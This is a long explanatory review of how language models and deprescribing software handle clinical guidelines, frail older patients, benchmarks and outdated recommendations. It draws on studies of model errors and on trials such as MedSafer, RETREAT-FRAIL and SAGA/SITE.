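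The researchers also tried other open models from 2025, using an automated score based on the clinician's marks. Gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 at its medium reasoning setting and 0.435 when it reasoned for longer. A smaller version scored 0.334. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.196, and MedGemma, a version of it with extra medical training, scored 0.239. Medical training therefore helped, but not nearly enough to make up for a weaker general model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also found that medical training improved exam results without a matching gain on real clinical cases.

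### The prescribing cascade that three products missed

Kaul and Khurshid tested three AI products that are sold to doctors, unlike the models in the NHS study. They used the case of the 87-year-old woman whose diltiazem had made her ankles swell. She also had atrial fibrillation, chronic heart failure and high blood pressure, and was unsteady on her feet. A recent scan showed that her heart was pumping more weakly than before.

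Swollen ankles look like a symptom of heart failure, so a doctor who doesn't suspect that the diltiazem is causing them will increase the furosemide. Changing the diltiazem first may allow the doctor to reduce the furosemide instead.

| Treatment | OpenEvidence's advice | Treating doctor's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem | Consider sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug | Stop it and use losartan instead |
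| Furosemide | Increase the dose | Reduce the dose |
| Metoprolol, twice a day | Consider the long-acting form, to treat blood pressure | Switch to the long-acting form, so that she takes it once a day |
| Further drugs | An SGLT2 inhibitor and spironolactone | None |

Kaul and Khurshid accept that OpenEvidence's advice correctly addressed the patient's weakened heart, the focus of heart failure guidelines. But it attributed her swelling to too much fluid and added tablets when she was already missing doses. Both plans included the same new form of metoprolol, though only the doctor chose it to simplify her treatment.

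ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare did slightly better, because both recognised that the missed doses mattered. Neither detected the cascade or recommended less furosemide.

The case description listed her medicines but not when she had started each one, so the products could identify a possible cascade only from diltiazem's known side effects. A much simpler tool, one of the hand-written rules in the NHS study, flags anyone with heart failure who takes diltiazem or verapamil. It would have correctly flagged her diltiazem, but it would not have linked the drug to her swollen ankles or suggested reducing the furosemide.

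Kaul and Khurshid chose this one published case to support their argument against relying on guidelines, and nobody knows how the woman would have fared on OpenEvidence's plan.

### When the guideline is the answer key

A developer who wanted to correct this behaviour would need a test that measures whether a model departs from a guideline for good or bad reasons. Several large tests instead measure how often a model's advice matches the guideline.

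For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a conversation between a patient and an adviser for each one. They first checked whether a model could identify the recommendation in a conversation that applied it. Then they removed the advice and checked whether the model would give it unprompted. Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but gave the right advice for only 22% to 63%. GPT-5 followed the most recommendations, at 63%. DeepSeek-R1 identified the most, at 90%, but followed only half.

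The models in this study followed guidelines too little, unlike those in the NHS study, but both studies found models that recognised relevant medical information and then failed to use it properly. A model can omit a guideline recommendation that one patient needs and follow one that does another patient more harm than good, but an adherence score counts only the omission as a mistake.

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) compares models' advice on lung cancer with a guideline rather than with what doctors actually did, because real treatment also depends on patients' preferences, the drugs available, hospital protocols and the doctor's experience. Thirteen oncologists traced 121 patients through the guideline's decision tree, which took more than 130 hours. This is sensible if the aim is to measure adherence, but it deliberately excludes patients' preferences from the reference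 answers.

Tests that let clinicians write the marking criteria can have the same problem. Clinicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench Professional, yet most of the clinical ones rest on guidelines or similar documents, which doctors follow much less closely in practice. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that clinicians who mark answers in the abstract rely on such documents instead of using all their experience. They also cite a study that found doctors may follow guidelines less closely when they treat their own relatives, perhaps because they tailor the care more.

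Marking criteria and actual care are hard to compare, however, and the figures for actual care come from studies published in 2003 and 2012. A criterion that comes from a guideline can still be right for the patient, as a reminder to check potassium usually is, so the reliance on guidelines doesn't show that the test penalises good individual care. But few of the clinical criteria come from anywhere else, so a model could earn most of the marks for clinical content without showing that it can adapt a guideline.

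Kaul and Khurshid also constructed an example in which an official document led to the wrong answer. A 28-year-old woman had been in hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis. Her doctors found an unusual variant in a gene linked to cystic fibrosis and gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, which resolved the pancreatitis. They turned this case into a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was that ivacaftor would work, "with low certainty". They ran the automatic checks from an existing test, RxQA, in which Google's Gemini compares each answer with the drug's official label. Drug labels don't discuss unapproved uses like this one, and Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer.

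When Kaul and Khurshid attached the published case report, Gemini chose the right answer. It also correctly rejected ivacaftor for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. Gemini could evidently reason about the individual patient, but not while it treated the label as the final authority. Pharmacists also check the questions in RxQA, so one might have caught the mistake.

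Few tests judge language models' answers against what happened to patients. Kaul and Khurshid examined a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 dealt at least nominally with treatment. In 702 of those, guidelines or human opinion supplied the correct answers. Only 16 evaluations were reusable tests of treatment based on real outcomes, which is one reason they want developers to train and test models on outcomes.

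### Familiar cases with one fact changed

Some researchers test adaptation more directly by taking a familiar kind of case and adding a fact that makes the usual answer wrong. They are looking for what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, a fixation on a method that has worked before.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions of this kind, known as mARC-QA. In one, a patient on a blood thinner has symptoms that suggest a brain bleed, but the question also states that the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still rated a bleed as likely enough to act on, though it was impossible. Another question involved a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed repeating the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. About half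 the questions included the option to seek more information, so a model could also fail by acting too soon.

The five doctors who took the test averaged 66%. The best models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored between 48% and 52%. They also gave wrong answers more consistently than their accuracy warranted, which the researchers interpreted as overconfidence. Because the questions were deliberately bizarre, the scores don't show how often a model would go wrong in an ordinary clinic. The models date from around the end of 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

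In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used less outlandish cases and far more of them, building 5,383 pairs that cover 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is a typical example of a disease. The second is almost the same, but the decisive findings are replaced so that a different disease is the right diagnosis. The main measure is how often a model that gets the first case right repeats that diagnosis for the second.

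GPT-5 made this mistake 52% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the first cases correctly but got both cases right in only 16% of the pairs. Larger models were no less prone to the mistake than smaller ones. The cases were difficult partly because Chen and colleagues kept only those in which two diseases were almost equally likely at the outset. Language models wrote the cases, but four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them.

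This test measures diagnosis, so it can't show whether a model would choose the wrong treatment for a frail patient. But the error resembles the one in the NHS study, where the 80-year-old looked like a typical heart patient except for her frailty. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports similar failures on four clinical reasoning tasks, even where models had the relevant knowledge, and concludes that making models bigger will not be enough to fix them.

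### Do the models of 2026 do better?

In a study published in November 2026, Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 3,200 invented cases based on BMJ Best Practice. The share of answers that matched the guidance rose from 71.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and to 96.2% when Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the exact passage it needed. Fewer than 1% of answers contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose. The models did worse at choosing treatments than at making diagnoses, partly because they left out safety checks or treatments meant for particular groups of patients.

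Some of this progress is in adapting advice to the patient. The cases follow the branches of each treatment plan, so the right answer may depend on another illness, a previous treatment that failed or a reason to avoid a drug. A model that scores well can handle many of the patient differences the guidance covers. The test doesn't show what the model would do when a patient differs in a way the guidance doesn't mention, as with the 87-year-old's cascade.

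The scoring also favours long answers. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that their criteria penalise omissions more heavily than unnecessary tests or referrals, so a model can gain marks by listing everything. Nine primary care doctors matched the guidance in only 50.5% of 200 cases, and in 70.0% after seeing an AI's recommendation. More than half of those cases belonged to hospital or specialist care, and doctors normally write short plans that put the most useful steps first. The gap between the doctors and the models therefore doesn't show that the models' plans would be better for patients, and a longer plan may well be worse for an older person with several illnesses.

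The patients in a test from August 2026 are more like those in the NHS study. *Coupled Graph--Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) presents ATLAS, a system for checking the medicines of older people with several conditions. ATLAS did better than the other systems tested in interactive cases from Asia, where a system has to gather information and revise its decisions. But it revised its decisions correctly only 44% of the time and met the strictest standard for a final answer in 24% of cases.

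Clinicians also compared ATLAS's answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview without knowing which was which. They preferred ATLAS in 28 of 40 cases and Gemini in 5, with 7 ties. They flagged a possibly unsafe recommendation in one ATLAS case and two Gemini cases. As in the NHS study, the systems rarely gave dangerous advice. They had much more trouble identifying what other information they needed about a patient and changing the plan to fit.

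## Can software help older people stop medicines safely?

In the NHS study, a language model advised a frail 80-year-old to restart four heart drugs that she had stopped. Guidelines usually cover when to start a drug but seldom when to stop it, which makes this kind of advice more likely. *Discontinuing Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* (Lin, 2026) quotes a review of international guidelines on preventing heart disease that found "little specific guidance" for doctors thinking of stopping a statin in an older person whose health is declining.

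The case for a drug can weaken as a patient ages, even if the evidence behind it stays the same. *Spread and scale of an electronic deprescribing software to improve health outcomes* lists changes in organ function, body weight, balance and sensitivity to drugs among the reasons side effects become more likely. A dose that suited someone at 65 may be too strong at 85, and by then the person may also be taking several more drugs. About a third of people aged 65 or over regularly take five or more, according to *Optimizing Medication Use in Older Adults in Primary Care* (Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026).

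Deprescribing is the planned, supervised reduction or stopping of medicines whose likely harm now exceeds their benefit. Software can help find such medicines, but it is harder to establish whether patients are better off afterwards.

### The Beers Criteria and STOPP/START

Specialists in the care of older people have published lists of potentially inappropriate medicines. The American Geriatrics Society updated its Beers Criteria in 2023, and a European panel's STOPP/START is now in its third version. STOPP lists drugs that a doctor should consider stopping, and START lists useful drugs that a patient may be missing.

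One STOPP rule advises against statins for preventing a first heart attack or stroke in people aged 85 or over who are frail and will probably live less than three years. This fits with evidence that statins take about 2.5 years to provide a benefit. But the rule would be wrong for an 86-year-old who has no trouble with the tablets and fears a stroke more than anything else.

The Beers Criteria advise older people to avoid benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives that includes diazepam, because they increase the risk of confusion and falls. The Beers panel recognises that this advice would be wrong for a woman who takes one to control epilepsy, but a program that checks only her age and list of medicines would miss this exception.

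The two lists also flag different numbers of people. *Assessing Potentially Inappropriate Medications in Seniors* cites a review of 62 studies, covering about 1.85 million people, that used earlier versions of the lists. Among older people living at home, 42.8% took at least one drug on the STOPP list and 58% took at least one on the Beers list. In hospital, the figures were 51.8% and 55.5%. Because each list flags about half of older patients, a warning can only be a reason to look more closely.

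### What happens when people stop

The best evidence on stopping a medicine comes from trials that randomly assign people already taking it to stop or continue. RETREAT-FRAIL was a trial of this kind for blood pressure drugs. In an earlier study of nursing-home residents aged 80 or over, those who took more than one such drug and had a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 130 died at twice the rate of the others. If the drugs caused the extra deaths, reducing them should save lives.

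Benetos (2025) reports a trial of this in 108 French nursing homes. The 1,048 residents fitted the same description and were 90 years old on average. For up to four years, doctors reduced the drugs step by step in one group and continued usual care in the other.

| Outcome | Drugs reduced | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| At least one fall | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Fracture | 7.8% | 9.2% |
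| Major cardiovascular event | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Acute heart failure | 12.7% | 11.0% |

The death rates were almost the same, with a margin of error from 14% lower to 21% higher in the group that reduced its drugs. The drugs therefore probably didn't cause most of the extra deaths in the earlier study. Serious illness can both lower blood pressure and cause death, which would produce the same pattern.

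GeriPal's *de intensify anti hypertensives for nursing home residents with dementia* argues against calling this result disappointing, since longer life is not the main reason to stop these drugs. The trial is fairly reassuring about safety, but the researchers designed it to detect a 25% fall in deaths, and it can't rule out a modest increase in heart attacks or strokes. It also found no clear improvement in falls, physical function or quality of life, and improving these would be a better reason to stop the drugs.

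The difference in treatment was also small. The average number of blood pressure drugs fell from 2.6 to 1.5 in one group and from 2.5 to 2.0 under usual care, perhaps because the same doctors treated both groups. Blood pressure differed by only about 4 points between the groups. Residents ended the trial on an average of 8.3 medicines of all kinds in one group and 8.6 in the other.

Reducing the drugs looked better the frailer the residents were. The death rate with drug reduction was 1.42 times the rate under usual care among the fittest residents and 0.89 times among the frailest. All the margins of error included no difference from usual care, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

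Researchers have done more work on stopping statins, but most of it is hard to interpret. Lin cites a review of 35 observational studies in which people who stopped had almost twice the death rate of those who continued. Doctors often stop statins because a patient is dying, which would create such a difference even if stopping did no harm. Trials could settle the matter, but they are hard to arrange. *Rationale and design of StAtins in Frail oldEr patients with ischemic Stroke* reports that ethical concerns prevented Dutch researchers from testing statin withdrawal in frail stroke patients.

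One early trial enrolled 381 people who were expected to live between a month and a year. After 60 days, 23.8% of those who stopped had died, compared with 20.3% of those who continued, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who stopped had a better quality of life.

A larger French trial, SAGA/SITE, reported results in 2026 for healthier people, who were at least 75, took a statin and had no history of cardiovascular disease. Primary Care Notebook's *SAGA/SITE study* reports that, among the 1,160 people in the main analysis, 7.2% of those who stopped the statin had died after three years, compared with 7.9% of those who continued. This met the researchers' standard for "non-inferiority", meaning that stopping was not worse than continuing by more than a margin they had fixed in advance.

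Several experts thought the trial was too small to support that conclusion. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to discontinuation of statins for primary prevention*, Carlos Guijarro points out that the researchers recruited only half as many people as planned, and half as many died as expected. The margin of error allowed for up to 2.6 percentage points more deaths among those who stopped, a large margin when only about 8% died. Robert Storey notes that 2.1% of those who stopped had a heart attack, compared with 1.4% of those who continued. Stopping didn't improve quality of life or relieve symptoms. On this evidence, a healthy 80-year-old who tolerates a statin gains little from stopping except having one fewer tablet to take.

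The STAREE trial, whose results came out in August 2026, tested starting a statin. According to the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026), researchers gave atorvastatin or a placebo to 9,971 Australians aged 70 or over who had no cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia. Over about six years, 6.0% of the statin group and 8.3% of the placebo group had a major cardiovascular event, so about 43 people would have to take the drug for six years for one of them to avoid an event. The statin did not significantly increase the number who survived without dementia or lasting disability.

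The STAREE result is a good reason for a fit 75-year-old to consider a statin, but it is much weaker evidence about a frail 88-year-old. The participants' average age was under 75, and the trial excluded people with dementia. A similar American trial, PREVENTABLE, compares the same dose of atorvastatin with a placebo in people aged 75 or over. According to Yale Medicine's *Pragmatic Evaluation of Events And Benefits of Lipid-lowering in Older Adults (PREVENTABLE)*, its main outcome combines death, dementia and persistent disability. PCORnet (2020), a US research network, lists the trial as running until 2027.

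STREAM is the trial whose participants are most like the patients doctors worry about. Aebi (2025) describes the plan to test stopping statins in older people with several illnesses in Switzerland, France and the Netherlands. DataLookout's *STREAM Trial* lists the trial as completed in 2026.

According to Lin's summary, an expert panel's guideline on stopping statins suggests stopping them at the end of life and otherwise continuing them in people over 65. The panel says some people with more than a year to live may also reasonably stop because of their own goals. For a frail 86-year-old who probably has two years left, a program based on STOPP would flag the statin, while one based on this guideline would leave the decision to the patient.

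### Tapering, and who has to agree

The body adapts to some drugs, so stopping them suddenly can cause new symptoms. A person who abruptly stops a benzodiazepine may have insomnia, anxiety or seizures. Suddenly stopping a beta-blocker can cause a racing heart or chest pain. Doctors avoid this by tapering, or reducing the dose in steps. The original illness can also return. For example, someone who stops a diuretic may start to retain fluid. Withdrawal and returning illness can look alike, so someone has to check on the patient after each step.

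Stopping blood pressure drugs under the RETREAT-FRAIL protocol took several steps. A senior consultant first reviewed each resident's blood pressure drugs and decided which ones had to continue for medical reasons. More than half the residents took at least one such drug. The resident's usual doctor then had to approve any changes to the others.

Doctors stopped only one drug per visit. They halved the dose of beta-blockers for a week before stopping them, and did the same with loop diuretics such as furosemide unless the dose was already low. They stopped other drugs immediately. They repeated the process at three months, six months and every six months after that if systolic pressure was still below 130 and the resident had no acute illness. If the pressure reached 160, they restarted the last drug at half the dose. Only 7 of the 528 residents in that group needed this.

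When a program recommends stopping a drug, the patient, or whoever decides on the patient's behalf, still has to agree. Families of nursing-home residents sometimes see deprescribing as a withdrawal of care. Storey suspects that SAGA/SITE had trouble recruiting because many people didn't want to give up a useful treatment just because of their age. Doctors hesitate too, especially in hospital, where they may be reluctant to change a drug that another doctor prescribed and will have to manage.

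### Software that applies the lists

Few doctors have time to check ten medicines against more than a hundred rules, and health services don't always do the checking for them. Smilovich, Kalsy and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging AI to Advance Age-Friendly Care in the Veterans Health Administration* that the US veterans' health system runs a deprescribing programme in more than 130 medical centres, but its record software has no standard check against the Beers Criteria.

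MedSafer, a Canadian program, checks a patient's medicines, diagnoses and laboratory results against rules from Beers, STOPP and similar sources. It sorts the drugs it flags into those that harm most people more than they help, those whose harms and benefits are closely balanced, and those that add little benefit. It also gives tapering instructions for drugs that need them.

*The MedSafer Study* (McDonald, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested the software in 11 Canadian hospitals. Every hospital began with usual care and switched to the software at a randomly chosen time. The researchers analysed 5,698 patients aged 65 or over who took five or more medicines and survived to go home. After the switch, the hospital team received a report from the software within three working days of a patient's admission. When the patient went home, the report also went to their usual doctor and pharmacy, and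 the patient received leaflets about stopping medicines.

Among patients taking a flagged drug, the share who stopped at least one rose from 29.8% to 55.4%, and a month later patients were still off 92.8% of the drugs that doctors had stopped. But the share of patients who had an adverse drug event in that month was about the same as under usual care (4.9% compared with 5.0%). An adverse drug event here means harm that a medicine or its withdrawal probably or definitely caused.

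A second trial, *Electronic Decision Support for Deprescribing in Older Adults Living in Long-Term Care* (McDonald, Estey and colleagues, 2025), added MedSafer to the quarterly medication reviews in five nursing homes. The share of residents who stopped or reduced at least one flagged drug rose from 12.7% to 36.4%. These figures overstate the software's effect, because deprescribing was already rising before some of the homes received it. They amount to a roughly fourfold increase in the odds, which fell to 1.58-fold after the researchers adjusted for differences between periods and between residents.

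In the nursing-home trial, the adjusted odds of falling were also 77% higher with the software. Residents who take fewer sedatives may move around more and so fall more often. Staff shortages may also have contributed, since the trial took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. In the hospital trial, falls were slightly less common with the software, though the difference could be due to chance.

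SENATOR, a European software program, applied the STOPP/START prescribing criteria and checked for drug interactions. Researchers tested it in six hospitals between 2016 and 2018, on patients aged 65 or over with at least three long-term conditions. *The effect of SENATOR* describes how staff placed the software's report in the patient's medical record and alerted a senior doctor to it. Doctors followed only about 15% of its STOPP/START advice, according to *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people*, and the patients had no fewer adverse drug reactions.

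In OPERAM, a doctor and a pharmacist used the software together to review all of a patient's medicines, and *Intervention protocol* shows that the process included a shared decision with the patient. The trial enrolled 2,008 people aged 70 or over in four European centres. Doctors carried out at least one STOPP/START recommendation for about 62% of the patients who had any. This figure isn't directly comparable with SENATOR's 15%, which is the share of all recommendations that doctors followed. A doctor who follows one recommendation out of six for every patient would score 17% by SENATOR's measure and 100% by OPERAM's.

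The OPERAM intervention did not significantly reduce hospital admissions caused by medicines. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* reports that the death rate was 10% lower with the intervention than with usual care, with a margin of error from 29% lower to 13% higher.

The table also lists PRIMA-eDS, a program that Oliveira and colleagues include in their review of 17 trials in primary care. The PRIMA-eDS trial followed patients in Austria, Britain, Germany and Italy for two years.

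| Trial | Patients | Changes to medicines | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafer, hospitals | 5,698 | 55.4% stopped a flagged drug, against 29.8% with usual care | Adverse drug events 4.9%, against 5.0% |
| MedSafer, nursing homes | 725 | 36.4% stopped or reduced a flagged drug, against 12.7% | More falls |
| SENATOR | Inpatients in six hospitals | Doctors followed about 15% of the advice | No fewer adverse drug reactions |
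| OPERAM | 2,008 | Doctors followed at least one recommendation for about 62% of eligible patients | No significant fall in drug-related admissions |
| PRIMA-eDS | 3,904 | About 0.45 fewer medicines per patient | No significant difference in admissions or deaths |

Across the 17 trials, software and pharmacists reduced potentially inappropriate medicines most reliably, though one of the five software trials found no effect. Reviews by family doctors alone did not reduce them. None of the methods had a significant effect on deaths.

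### Why fewer pills may not mean better health

One explanation, plausible for SENATOR, is that doctors ignored too much of the advice. The STOPP/START panel wants trained doctors or pharmacists to explain the software's recommendations to the treating doctor. But low uptake can't be the whole explanation. *A systematic review of the evidence for deprescribing interventions among older people* describes a hospital trial of STOPPFrail, a version of STOPP for frail people, in which doctors accepted 88% of the recommendations. The trial found no significant difference in unplanned admissions or deaths.

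In the MedSafer hospital trial, the software led about 22 more patients in every 100 to stop a flagged drug. Even if one in 20 of them would otherwise have been harmed by that drug within a month, a high rate for a medicine taken for years, the software would have prevented only about 1 adverse event per 100 patients. But the trial had only enough patients to detect a fall of 4.8 per 100. The researchers had also expected 15% of patients to have an adverse drug event, and only 5% did, so there was less harm to prevent.

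MedSafer most often flagged acid-suppressing drugs, sedatives, gabapentinoids (drugs for nerve pain and epilepsy) and diabetes drugs in patients whose blood sugar was already low enough. But the adverse events mostly came from other drugs, namely blood thinners, diuretics, opioids and the steroid prednisone. Many patients need those drugs, so a rule against them would often be wrong.

A one-month trial is long enough to detect withdrawal reactions but too short to detect most of the fractures that a sedative might cause over several years, or the heart attacks that a statin would have prevented. It can therefore miss both the benefits and the harms of stopping.

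Finally, an average effect of zero can hide opposite effects, such as a fall prevented in one resident and heart failure caused in another. In that case, better choices about which patients should stop the drug would improve health, even though stopping it in everyone does not. No trial has yet shown that software can choose patients that well.

Taking fewer pills can still be worthwhile if the patient's health stays the same. Fewer pills cost less and take less effort, and some patients simply prefer to take fewer. This is a more modest benefit than preventing falls or deaths, and it depends on what the patient wants.

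### Language models that read the notes

Hand-written rules need coded data, but the reason for a prescription is often in the doctors' notes, which language models can read. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the records of people aged 65 or over who took at least five medicines and had come to a US emergency department in early 2022.

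The researchers began with 180 rules from the 2023 Beers Criteria, version 3 of STOPP and GEMS-Rx, a list for emergency departments. Six doctors and a pharmacist rated how much risk each rule addressed and how easily software could check it against a record, and the researchers kept the 81 rated best. They cited the STOPP rule on statins as an example of one that is difficult for software to check, because "established frailty" and a short life expectancy are hard to measure from a record.

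GPT-4o then worked in two steps. It first picked out any rules that might concern each drug, using only the list of medicines. Next, it checked these rules against the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results, latest progress note and discharge summary to determine which applied. An earlier attempt to do everything at once had produced simple reasoning errors. Two medical students did the same task on the same 626 medicines, and emergency doctors settled the disagreements between the students and the model.

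The model did well at the first step. When it reported that a rule might concern a drug, it was right 83% of the time, and it was right more often than the students when they disagreed. It did much worse at the second step, where only 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct. It recommended stopping 11.6% of the medicines, compared with 1.9% for the students.

More than half of the errors came from rules with complicated conditions, and about 39% from missing or ambiguous information. For example, under one rule, people with certain abnormal salt levels or a history of gout should not take thiazide diuretics. GPT-4o had no current salt levels for one patient, but it recommended stopping the drug because the patient had kidney disease, which can disturb those levels. In another case it recommended stopping warfarin, a blood thinner, because the patient's blood was slow to clot,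 which is the drug's intended effect. The most dangerous advice was to stop a blood thinner in a patient who had recently had a clot.

Socrates and colleagues hoped the model could pass difficult cases to a doctor. Passing cases on helped only a little, because the model was too confident. Its stated confidence in a recommendation never fell below 54.5%, even when it was wrong.

The task was also hard for people. In a trial run, the two students agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on which drugs to stop, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The emergency doctors reviewed only the cases where the model and a student disagreed, so they could have missed mistakes that both made. No specialist in the care of older people helped to choose the rules. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones probably handle complicated conditions better, but they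 would still need to identify missing test results and request them.

GPT-4o recommended stopping too many drugs, the opposite of the NHS model's mistake with the frail 80-year-old. The two studies used different models and different instructions. Socrates and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of reasons to stop drugs, which may have biased it toward stopping them.

RxReduce, from October 2026, covers only proton pump inhibitors, the acid-suppressing drugs that patients often continue after they need them. In Michaels, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *RxReduce*, the system used Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models to examine patients leaving a California hospital. A long hospital stay can produce thousands of notes, too many for the models to read at once. The system therefore worked in stages:

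1. A language model summarised each note and marked whether it contained anything relevant to acid-suppressing drugs.
2. The system stored each summary together with the full note, so that it could search for the useful ones.
3. It collected the relevant notes, the patient's diagnoses and the details of the hospital stay in a log.
4. The model applied a published flow chart to the log, chose "continue", "deprescribe" or "stop", and explained its choice with references to the record.

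The system made the right choice in 37 of 43 cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found, was 0.84 out of 1. The score was 0.70 when the system searched the full notes without summaries and 0.66 when it searched only the summaries. The summaries seem to have helped it find the right note, while the full text supplied details the summaries left out.

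These results are encouraging for a narrow task, but they come from only 43 cases, six of which the team invented. The team also labelled the cases itself, with a final check by one pharmacist. It used the same cases for development and testing, which tends to make a system look better than it is. Some of the labels were debatable. Michaels and colleagues illustrate "deprescribe" with a patient who has finished treatment for a stomach infection and has no symptoms, but they labelled a similar invented patient "stop".

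A patient who wrongly continues an acid-suppressing drug takes a needless tablet and may have side effects, while one who wrongly stops may lose protection against a bleeding ulcer. The flow chart recommends continuing the drug for people at risk of bleeding who regularly take anti-inflammatory painkillers, and some of them buy those painkillers without a prescription. If nobody has recorded that, a better search of the notes won't find it, and someone has to ask the patient.

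Neither study followed patients to see whether they stopped a drug or how they fared. Neither tested whether the model could plan a taper, although the failures in the NHS study included unsafe ways of stopping a drug. Socrates and colleagues suggest that the model could pick out the relevant rules and leave the decision to a clinician, who would also have to plan the withdrawal and get the patient's agreement.

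## How often do guidelines change, and which counts when authorities disagree?

Deprescribing software applies lists that panels keep rewriting. Other guidelines go out of date too, and researchers have measured how quickly.

### How long a recommendation lasts

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) examined 17 of a US agency's guidelines that were still in circulation. The researchers asked experts what had changed and searched for new evidence. They found that seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid, but they reached no conclusion about the last. They estimated that half of the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years, so they advised panels to check each guideline every three years. The agency, AHRQ (2002), concluded that it should withdraw almost half of them.

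A single recommendation can be wrong even when most of a guideline is sound, so later researchers measured how long individual recommendations lasted. *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations* sets out a method borrowed from studies of how long patients survive. It measures the time from the start of the panel's search for evidence to the publication of a study important enough that the panel may have to change the recommendation. Researchers then followed 113 recommendations from four guidelines.

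| Years since the search for evidence | Recommendations still valid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 81.3% |
| 4 | 77.8% |

If these rates held elsewhere, a system that drew on 1,000 recommendations would have about 80 doubtful ones after one year and about 220 after four years. But the sample is only four guidelines, and the rate surely differs between fast-moving fields such as cancer and slower ones. The time is also counted from the search for evidence, so some of it has already passed when the panel publishes a recommendation.

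A recommendation that is outdated in this sense may still be official policy, because the method records when the evidence changed, not when the panel responded. The researchers had to retrieve 39,136 references to find the 69 that mattered, which affected 25 of the recommendations.

New evidence sometimes contradicts old advice rather than refining it. In a medical reversal, a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less, or than the older treatment it replaced. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals in more than 3,000 trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals in 1,542 trials, or 4%, in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. But two-thirds of those trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversed. Of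 the 495 trials that tested established practices, 13% were reversals.

Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, so it doesn't follow that 13% of established cancer care is useless. A single trial can also be wrong. The cancer researchers started with 68 possible reversals and dropped four that systematic reviews had refuted. Reviews confirmed 20 of the remaining 64, but 41 had no meta-analysis to check them against. Software that dropped a recommendation as soon as one trial contradicted it would sometimes drop good advice, so waiting for a panel to weigh the trial has some value.

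### Living guidelines

Panels can shorten the wait by producing a living guideline. They search for evidence continuously and change individual recommendations when new evidence justifies it, instead of revising the whole document every few years. The approach became common during the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors had almost no evidence at first and then a great deal of it.

*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations from 26 guidelines. The median lifespan was 739 days overall but 354 days for recommendations about treatments and other interventions. A quarter of the recommendations ended between day 739 and day 781, which suggests panels retired many of them together. Covid-19 is an extreme case, so a living guideline on arthritis would probably change far less often.

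If a hospital had programmed all 1,182 recommendations into its software, almost 600 of them would have changed or disappeared in about two years. An annual update would leave some of its advice wrong for months. To keep up, the software needs a version number and date for each recommendation, and the panel has to announce changes in a form that a computer can read. The panel also has to announce withdrawals, because a program that only looks for new text won't detect them. The hospital needs a record of which version the software used on a given day, or nobody can tell later whether a doctor received bad advice or advice that was right at the time.

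### Aspirin: the same drug, four changed answers

In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommended that people in their fifties take low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke if their ten-year risk of having one was at least 10%. They also had to have no increased risk of bleeding, a life expectancy of at least ten years and the willingness to take aspirin daily for that long. In 2022 the panel changed its advice for every age group from 40 up.

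| Age, with a ten-year risk of at least 10% | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | Too little evidence to advise | Decide individually |
| 50–59 | Start aspirin | Decide individually |
| 60–69 | Decide individually | Do not start |
| 70 and over | Too little evidence to advise | Do not start |

In between, three large trials published in 2018 found that aspirin brought little or no benefit to people without known heart disease and caused more bleeding. The task force also became less sure that aspirin prevents bowel cancer, which had counted in aspirin's favour in 2016.

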